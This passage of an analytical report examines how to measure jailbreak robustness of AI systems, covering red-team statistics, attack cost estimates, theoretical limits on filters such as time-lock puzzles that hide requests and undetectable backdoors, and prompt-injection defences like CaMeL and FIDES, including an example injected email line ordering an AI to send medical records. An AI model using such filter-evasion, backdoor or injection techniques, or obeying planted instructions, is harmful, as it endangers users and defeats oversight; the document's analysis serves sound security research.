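Suppose a school hires a team to find a jailbreak that makes its tutoring assistant write whole essays, and the team finds none. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that such a jailbreak exists. Let *d* be the power of the search, meaning the probability that the team would find a jailbreak if there were one. After a failed search, the probability that a jailbreak exists is

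*p*(1 − *d*) / ( *p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p* ).

If *p* = 90% and *d* = 80%, then among 100 schools in this position, 90 have an assistant with a jailbreak, and the teams find it in 72 of them. The teams find nothing at the other 28 schools, where 18 assistants have a jailbreak and 10 do not. So even though the search finds 80% of jailbreaks, the probability that one exists after a failed search is 18/28, or 64%.

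| Power of the search | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

The starting probability that a jailbreak exists depends on the kind of jailbreak. For a jailbreak of any kind, even 90% may be too low, since people have broken almost every public system. For a universal jailbreak of a well-defended system, a lower figure is reasonable.

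A second failed search with the same power would reduce 64% to 26%, but only if the second team's chance of success did not depend on the first team's failure. A team with the same training and favourite tricks would add much less. It is hard to tell how different two searches are. Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single one. But the three together had three times as many contests as the single model, and the combined count equals their total number of wins, so any two inputs that weren't identical counted as distinct. The inputs could have exploited the same weakness in different words.

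Developers can estimate the power of a search by giving the same team, with the same time and tools, systems with known weaknesses and counting how many of the weaknesses it finds. The 29 AgentDojo scenarios can serve as such a test, because at least one person had broken each of them. The search program broke 20 of the 29 (69%), which gives a 95% confidence interval for its power of roughly 51% to 83%. If this program attacked a similar system and failed, a starting probability of 90% that the system has a weakness would fall to between 61% and 82%.

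An estimate like this is probably too high for a new system, because the weaknesses that nobody has found yet may be harder to find than the known ones.

The later bounties show how large this error can be. Testers found four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system in 695,000 queries. If universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system had turned up at the same average rate, the chance of finding none in 569,000 queries would have been

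*e*^(−4 × 569/695) ≈ 3.8%.

That would make the power of the search 96%, and its failure would reduce a starting probability of 90% to 25%. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The new filters had made jailbreaks harder to find, so a search that would probably have found them in the old system missed them in the new one.

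For the final system, the same calculation gives a power of 68% and leaves a probability of 74%. This figure also assumes that universal jailbreaks are as easy to find as in the oldest system, so the bounty provides even less reassurance than the calculation suggests.

### What a report has to disclose

Most developers will not publish an estimate of their search's power, so readers have to judge it from how the developer ran the test.

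The attackers' access includes both what they could send and what they could see in return. When Nasr and colleagues searched for ways past filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, so it could measure its progress. A team that sees only refusals can't search as effectively, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness.

Attackers also do better if they know how the defence works. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and compares the two runs. Without a description of MELON, the search program succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, and with a full description it succeeded 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence. If a developer withholds those details, the test partly measures whether attackers can guess the design.

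Red-teaming effort is hard to measure precisely. Sharma and colleagues estimated their 4,720 hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate. Fewer than half of the people they invited took an active part, so counting everyone invited would have overstated the size of the team.

The attackers' skill can matter as much as their number. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every entrant used the same language model, and the attacking programs' success rates still differed by up to 23 percentage points. Attackers also need skill in the subject being tested. Li and colleagues' red-teamers, who had no technical training in biosecurity, struggled to extract specialist biology from a model within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. Models used as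 attackers may also refuse to write an attack because of their own safety training.

Readers also need to know what the attackers were paid for. In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, participants earned a reward once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to seek better answers. Many of the best-scoring reports reworded questions to sound harmless, or elicited very long replies that scored points with the automated grader. Some of the effort therefore went into beating the grader, and might have gone into beating the classifiers under different rules.

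The stopping rule matters because a developer that is free to end a search at any time can end it before anyone succeeds. If Anthropic had ended the public demonstration after five days, it could truthfully have reported that hundreds of people had tried and none had got through all eight questions. But it had announced the closing date in advance and kept to it. A report should give the planned length of the search and the reason it ended.

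Finally, the report should list every success, including those the developer thinks should not count, along with the number of attempts. One participant in the first bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a software bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier was triggered. Sharma and colleagues disclosed this and left it out of their results. That was fair for a claim about the classifier, but a customer who buys the whole system would count it as a break. The universal jailbreaks that experts found in the two-stage system appear in the footnote to the paper, but Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, does not mention them.

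## Can robustness be measured by the cost of breaking a model?

An attacker with more time or money might find a jailbreak that a well-run search missed, so some researchers try to estimate how much time or money that would take. Security engineers call the effort needed to breach a system its work factor. For example, a 56-bit encryption key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would try them all in just over two years. The same computer would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key, which makes guessing that key impractical, though still possible in principle.

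A claim about the cost of breaking a language model can be true even if the model has jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should try to make attacks too expensive rather than seek perfect robustness.

The encryption example assumes that no shortcut beats guessing. Cryptographers have looked for such shortcuts for decades, whereas jailbreakers already have many and keep finding more. Any attack that works puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking a model, but a true lower limit would have to cover every possible attack, including those not yet invented. Each published lower limit covers only one way of searching for attacks.

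### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in arithmetic operations to compare very different attacks on one scale. Running a model takes about 2*NL* operations, where *N* is its number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens it processes. They add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. They plot the average total per request against the share of 200 harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded, as the attacker's budget rises to ten attempts. They call this a risk-compute curve and summarise it by the amount of computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

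The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, that each of three attacks needed to reach a 50% success rate. GCG searches for a string of tokens, PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request, and the third attack picks ready-made templates at random.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Template success after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
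| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 94% |

All three attacks on the untrained version of Tulu 3 eventually succeeded on every request. Their reported success rates would all be 100%, even though GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests.

An attacker who knows this will use the templates, so the cost of breaking a model is the cost of the cheapest attack. From the smaller to the larger of the two Qwen models, the cost of GCG rises twentyfold, but the cost of the templates rises less than threefold. A developer who tested only with GCG could truthfully report a twentyfold improvement, even though it would make little difference to an attacker using the templates.

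The totals look too low. By the paper's formula and text lengths, a single verdict from its eight-billion-parameter judge model takes about 30 trillion operations, more than several of the totals in the table. The large differences between attacks are more reliable. Counting operations also leaves out human work, and the templates need few operations partly because other people had already spent time inventing them.

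### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures cost in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* starts from 67 techniques, most adapted from public papers, code and forums. Twenty-three can be used alone to make a harmful request, for instance by presenting it as part of a story. The others add pressure, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first reply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static.

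The requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. To save money, the testers tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining combinations on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

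| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two prices are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also models an attacker who tries one combination at a time, screens it on eight requests, confirms a promising one on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. This calculation adds a penalty when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, since variants of the same trick reveal only one weakness.

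The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on how it is calculated. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a simple average of $24, a cost of $206 for an attacker who screens first, and a cost of $954 for one who doesn't. The ranking of the models stayed the same however FAR.AI varied its assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than any of the dollar figures.

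### How zero successes become a lower bound

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate an average cost per jailbreak. Instead, it used the rule of three to estimate a lower bound on the expected cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the combinations in the pool work. An attacker who draws from the same pool should therefore expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works. If each test cost $40, for example, the lower bound would be 333 × $40, or about $13,300.

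This is a bound on the average cost. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who spent a tenth of that sum would still have about a 9% chance of success.

FAR.AI reports the same figure of $14,200 for all twelve model-domain pairs in which the random search found nothing, although its formula uses each model's own price per query. The figure looks like a shared upper limit on what the test could measure, so we can't conclude from it that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to break.

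In two of the twelve pairings, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, the judge's tendency to miss real jailbreaks may have affected the result. Even so, ten of the expert's combinations passed the 75% threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with these results. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Other developers already use the defences this takes, so a model that fails, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, lacks protection that its developer could have added. Passing means that a model has withstood a set of static attacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, but noted that they can work especially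 well against the most robust models.

All four models have since had competitors or successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released as recently as November 2026, but it reports a success rate for attacks instead of a cost. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to break Astra and 18 to break Neon. Converting these counts into prices would require the cost of an attempt, and a break on one request may not be a universal jailbreak.

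### Hours of expert work

For the best-defended systems, most of the effort may go into devising an attack that works. The UK's AI Security Institute records how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads the team, gives several of these times in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
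| One model, other harmful topics against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the change over six months as a fortyfold difference in expert effort. The earlier model took ten minutes because it was vulnerable to a public attack the team already knew. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' spending on classifiers and training, not to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition, the more capable models were only slightly more robust.

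The difference between domains explains how a developer can report strong safeguards in the same week that people post jailbreaks online. A five-hour figure for biology doesn't apply to other domains, so a claim about the effort needed to break a model has to name the domain as well as the system.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This does not show that progress had stopped since the earlier seven-hour result, because hacking is a different domain from biology, tips may fall short of a universal jailbreak, and the team had gained months of practice. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave says that, in FAR.AI's experience, finding a universal jailbreak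 of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic systems takes on the order of weeks.

Davies calls hours a rough measure. They depend on who is doing the work, and they exclude the two years that the institute's team had already spent developing its methods. A beginner might need months to do what the team does in an afternoon, or might never manage it. If the team builds a better tool, the time falls even though the model has not changed.

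### Why the price may not hold

Any of these figures can fall sharply if the attacker searches differently. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations became universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones, so someone with experience needs about a twelfth as many tries. The $14,200 bound applies only to an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool. Gleave's estimate of weeks implies that universal jailbreaks of such systems exist and that experts find them by other means.

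Automation further lowers the cost of breaking a model. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Once a program can do part of an expert's job, that part costs only as much as running the program, which gets cheaper as computing does.

Encryption also differs from jailbreaking in how much an attacker can reuse. Guessing one customer's key reveals nothing about the next customer's, so the attacker has to pay the full cost again. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on many requests and share it with others. If a hundred people split the $14,000 cost of finding one, each pays $140, and the next person they give it to pays nothing. The pupil who wants an essay from the school's assistant would never spend $58 on finding a jailbreak, but could use one that a classmate posted.

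Jailbreaks can also work on models other than the one they were made for. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model, so that attacker spent nothing on the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw a weaker effect with GCG strings. Strings prepared on a model with half a billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a model with eight billion, with no search on the larger model.

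When the cost of breaking a model falls, developers can raise it again by repairing weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the leading systems to zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use attracts attention and leads to a repair.

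How long a jailbreak keeps working matters as much as the cost of finding it. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and lasts a week, continuous access costs $2,000 a day. If it lasts a year, access costs about $38 a day. A developer that halves its repair time doubles the daily cost without making jailbreaks any harder to find. Faster repair helps against an attacker who needs the model's assistance for months, but not against one who needs a single answer and gets it on the first day.

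Evaluators also have to weigh the attacker's costs against what the jailbreak provides. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. The cost of finding a jailbreak is little evidence of any of these. A $50 jailbreak that yields only what a library book contains is less worrying than a $50,000 jailbreak that yields a working weapon design.

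### When both sides spend more

If attackers and developers both get more computing power, the computation needed for an attack may rise or fall relative to that needed for defence. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this mainly on text classifiers, because a successful attack on a classifier is easy to define. In one experiment they taught models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to recognise spam. They then trained the models on messages altered by attacks, and recorded how much computation GCG needed to succeed 2% of the time.

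For a model of a given size, the results follow a rule of roughly this form:

attack computation ∝ (defence computation)^*b*, with *b* below 1.

For example, if *b* were 0.5, a developer would have to spend four times as much on training to make the attacker spend twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size studied, but the same spending on defence forced the attacker to spend more when the model was larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually cost more than defending it.

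That reversal is an extrapolation. Size alone did not help, and without the extra training, some models were easier to attack than others a fiftieth of their size. The training protected models mainly against attacks like those they had seen. Models trained on attack strings at the end of a message gained little reliable protection against strings at the beginning, whatever their size.

The exponent also doesn't account for how often each side spends compute. A developer trains a model once, and the training protects it against all attackers, while in these experiments the attacker ran a new search for every message. This favours the developer, even with *b* below 1, as long as attackers cannot reuse their results. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, because after one attacker finds it, others can use it without repeating the search.

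### Is an expensive break still a break?

Suppose an automated search takes three days to find a universal jailbreak. Some researchers would say that the defence has failed, since an attack exists and will only get cheaper. Others would say that it has succeeded if few people who want to cause harm can run such a search. The search time does little to resolve this disagreement unless the hardware is also described. At $2 an hour per graphics card, a three-day search costs $144 on one rented card and $14,400 on a hundred.

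Two people who break models professionally interpret the recent evidence differently. Gleave argued for a decade that attackers had the advantage, but now thinks defenders can win, at least when the attacker needs detailed help over many messages. The attacker must then keep the model complying for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor, which is much harder than making a classifier err once. Davies, whose team had broken every model it tried, said in December 2025 that developers were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

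Gleave and Davies disagree more about which attacker to worry about than about the facts. Gleave accepts that current safeguards probably would not stop a state or a well-funded criminal gang, and Davies accepts that some models have become much harder to break. A defence that takes weeks of expert work to break is robust against a school pupil and most people with a grudge.

The cost of breaking any one model may matter less to the public than the cost of breaking the least robust model that can do what an attacker wants. An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, which costs $58 to break, compared with more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. The attacker can also try a model whose weights anyone can download, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one of those.

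## What can no filter or test establish, and can system design make up for it?

Red-teaming results and cost estimates describe attacks that somebody has tried, so a better attack can always overturn conclusions drawn from them. Some theorists have instead proved several limits on what any safeguard or test of a given kind can do, however much a developer spends on it. Each limit depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and those assumptions determine how much the limit matters for a real product.

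### A rare behaviour and a long prompt

Safety training makes forbidden behaviour rare but may not remove it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) ask whether making it rare is enough. They treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before the user types anything, the bad writer has a small weight, α. Prompt text that the bad writer is more likely to produce than the good one counts as evidence for the bad writer and raises its weight.

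Suppose the school's tutoring assistant is a mixture of a tutor, who only gives hints, and a ghostwriter, who writes whole essays. The ghostwriter starts with a weight of one in a billion. A pupil then fills the prompt with sentences typical of the ghostwriter. If each sentence is about 148 (*e*⁵) times as likely to come from the ghostwriter as from the tutor, the ghostwriter's weight rises to 33% after four sentences and 99% after five.

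Write β for the exponent, which is 5 here. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad writer's average score never rises above some negative level. They prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

sentences can bring the average score of the model's next sentence to within ε of that level, or below it. With ε = 0.1, the pupil needs 4.9 sentences. If further training made the ghostwriter another billion times rarer, the pupil would need only about four more. If the school generated 100 replies each time and showed the pupil only the best-behaved one, that would add about one.

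To test this on Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the chat model to be disagreeable, then gave sentences from the copy to the original. They estimated that about three sentences would make the original disagreeable, and it changed at around that point. A standard instruction to behave well, placed at the start of the prompt, delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it tested a change of attitude in a 2023 model. It may be easier to make a model drop a friendly tone than to make it stop refusing to explain how to make a weapon.

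The abstract states that, within this framework, any behaviour the model has a nonzero probability of showing can be triggered by some prompt. The framework's two conditions are demanding. The two writers must remain distinguishable however long the text grows, and the bad writer must stay bad whatever the prompt contains. Nobody can easily check these conditions in a commercial model, because no known method separates a real model into two writers. Wolf and colleagues used the retrained copy as a stand-in.

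A developer still can't argue that attackers will be unable to elicit a behaviour just because it is rare. But the theorem does not cover behaviour that training has completely removed, or safeguards that change the model's internal activity while it writes. Wolf and colleagues also suggest limiting the length of prompts, although a limit of five sentences would make most products useless. The theorem is also about how the model behaves, not what it knows. If a model has never learned a piece of chemistry, a prompt that makes it act like a reckless chemist will get a confident but wrong answer.

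### Meaning that a filter cannot check

A developer who accepts that the model will sometimes fail might put a filter around it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a filter that classifies text by its meaning cannot be perfect.

Judging what the programs in a model's input or output will do is an undecidable problem, meaning that no filter can get every case right. If a filter could always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files, it could also tell whether any harmless program *P* ever finishes. It would only have to check a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the files, since that program does damage only if *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

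Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't analyse. Such a filter will never let a harmful program through, but it will also block many harmless ones.

Their next argument does apply to text of limited length. Suppose a user asks the model to reply in a code the filter does not know. Any permitted text could then be a coded version of a forbidden one, since some code maps one to the other. If the filter has to block every coded version of a forbidden text, it must block either everything or nothing.

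This argument holds only if the model can apply the code accurately and the filter reads only the reply. A filter that also reads the request may find the instructions for the code there, and the developer can refuse requests for replies in an unexplained code. Anthropic's later classifiers, for example, read the reply together with the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover filters of this kind.

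The remaining argument, which involves no code, concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. The user splits a forbidden goal into harmless parts and requests each in a separate conversation. A pupil could ask the tutoring assistant for an outline of an essay on *Macbeth*, then for advice on a quotation, then for help with a clumsy paragraph. Each request is ordinary tutoring, but the pupil can combine the answers into something close to a finished essay. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious software whose functions each have innocent uses.

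In the extreme case, a filter permits only two replies, and the user has the model use them to convey one bit of a forbidden text in each conversation. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character essay would take 16,000 conversations, which any provider that monitors its customers' accounts ought to notice.

Splitting a request helps only someone who knows which parts to ask for and how to fit them together. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a user who could put them in the right order would already know the text. Mosaic prompts are therefore most useful to an expert with a few gaps to fill, and a developer can still claim that a safeguard stops beginners. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which do not depend on judging each text in isolation.

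### A message that the filter has no time to open

Developers usually want filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that anyone can create quickly but that can only be solved with an amount of computation set by its creator.

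In a toy version, the sender picks two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77. The solver has to start from 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴, which is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still fast, but cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, even with many computers.

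The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program writes the prompt, using the hidden data in place of the random numbers it would normally use to choose words. The data look random, so the prompt looks like any other prompt from that program. The model recovers the data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

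Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a model that no fast filter can protect. They built this model to decode hidden messages. The theorem therefore rules out a method of building fast filters that works for every model, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT has this weakness. Models don't ordinarily search a prompt about gardening for encrypted instructions. An attacker could tell a model to do so, but that request would be unencrypted, so the filter could read it.

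Ball and colleagues answer the objection that the model is contrived by pointing to the history of cryptography. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. This shows that an artificial attack can become a real one, but not how often that happens. The risk is more serious if a buyer doesn't trust whoever trained the model, since they could build in the decoding on purpose. Ball and colleagues prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time than the model will fail.

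They also construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter on the model's output can tell harmful replies from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore less relevant to bomb instructions, which an expert can recognise by reading them, than to their example of a long business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of customer.

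The theorems about prompts don't cover filters that can examine the model's internal activity, as the last of Anthropic's tested systems does. The main theorem also doesn't apply to filters with about as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues see little use for filters that powerful, and criticize a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that this guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues object that an owner with a trusted system that intelligent would not need the untrusted one. This assumes that the guard could do the other system's job, but if it only makes predictions, an owner who wants something done may still need an agent.

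### Backdoors that testing does not find

So far the attacker has been a user, but whoever trains a model can also sabotage it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, without the bank finding out.

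A company that builds a classifier to screen a bank's applications can hide a backdoor in it using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier with whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise the classifier works normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoor changes the answer. Forgery is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, so even a billion clean tests would give the bank no evidence about whether the backdoor exists.

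This construction works on any classifier, but someone who examined the network itself might notice the extra component. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor so well that no efficient program can find it, even given the complete network and its training data. The saboteur follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain other mathematical problems are hard, including one from the family that underlies some modern encryption.

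The result also limits the robustness certificates developed for image classifiers. Suppose a fast program could validly certify that honestly trained networks of this kind are robust. It would have to reject the sabotaged versions, because every input to them has an adversarial example close by. The program could then tell honest networks from sabotaged ones, which the proof rules out for any fast program. A fast and valid certifier must therefore fail to certify the honest networks as well.

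The bank has some remedies. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the training procedure, but producing such a proof takes far more work than the training. It could also add noise to the inputs through randomized smoothing, which protects against a backdoor that needs only small input changes, even if nobody has found it. But a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need larger changes. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary retraining does not change.

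Their proofs are about classifiers, not language models that write text. But the filters around a language model are often classifiers, so a developer that buys one from a supplier it doesn't trust has the same problem as the bank. A developer can avoid this problem by training its own filter with random numbers it controls.

The theorems in the four papers show that a claim about every possible input can't rest on testing the system from outside or on a filter that judges each text by its meaning. They don't rule out claims about limited attackers. Forty testers may have spent 2,000 hours on a system without finding a universal jailbreak, even if some very long prompt, secret code or forged signature would defeat it. The theorems also don't estimate how hard it would be to break a particular product.

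### Limiting what a text can do

A developer can limit the damage a dangerous text does if it gets through, instead of trying to recognise every such text. This approach has made the most progress against prompt injection. An agent, a model that can use tools such as email and calendars, may follow instructions planted in outside material because it receives that material and the user's request as one stream of text.

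*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a teacher tells an assistant, "Send the trip form to the parent who emailed me this morning." The email contains a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to send the class's medical records to a stranger.

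1. A planning model receives the teacher's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the parent's address, fetches the trip form and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
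4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows forms to go only to known addresses, the interpreter stops at an unknown one and asks the teacher.

The hidden line can't cause the assistant to send the medical records, because the program contains no step that fetches them, and the planning model wrote the program without reading the email. This remains true even if the line gives the attacker complete control of the second model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. Willison contrasts this with defences that use a model to detect injections, where a detection rate of 99% is "a failing grade" because attackers will look for the 1% that the model misses.

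The last two steps fix a weakness in Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern of 2023. That design also separated a planning model from a reading model, but the hidden line could still have made the reading model return the stranger's address, and the trip form would have gone there. With CaMeL, the form still goes to the stranger unless someone has written a policy rule restricting recipients.

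*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a testbed of simulated office work, while completing a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL's inventors nevertheless say they have not solved prompt injection. Users or their employers have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Strict policies make the system ask for permission often, and people who see many such requests start to approve everything.

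### Labels in place of a fixed plan

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before the system reads any of the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft that plans one step at a time. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both sources were, and only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one note and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

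FIDES then lets an agent take a consequential step, such as paying a bill, only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision, and lets it send information only to people on the reader list. The planning model can keep working after it fetches an untrusted email by leaving the email in a variable, as in CaMeL. It can also get a yes-or-no answer about the email from a separate model, such as whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker may be able to change that answer but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the planning model.

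Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With the rules in force, none did, after the researchers excluded a few that AgentDojo had counted as successes but that broke no rule. This perfect score is partly due to the test setup, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company deploying such a system has to choose the labels before it knows where attacks will come from, and the guarantee does not cover an email field that it wrongly labels as trusted.

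The rules also stopped the agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

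Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables, and a stronger reasoning model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But the design itself also causes some of the loss. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. An agent that follows instructions in a file for its owner would also follow an attacker's instructions in the same file, so FIDES refuses to follow them.

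### Progress in 2026

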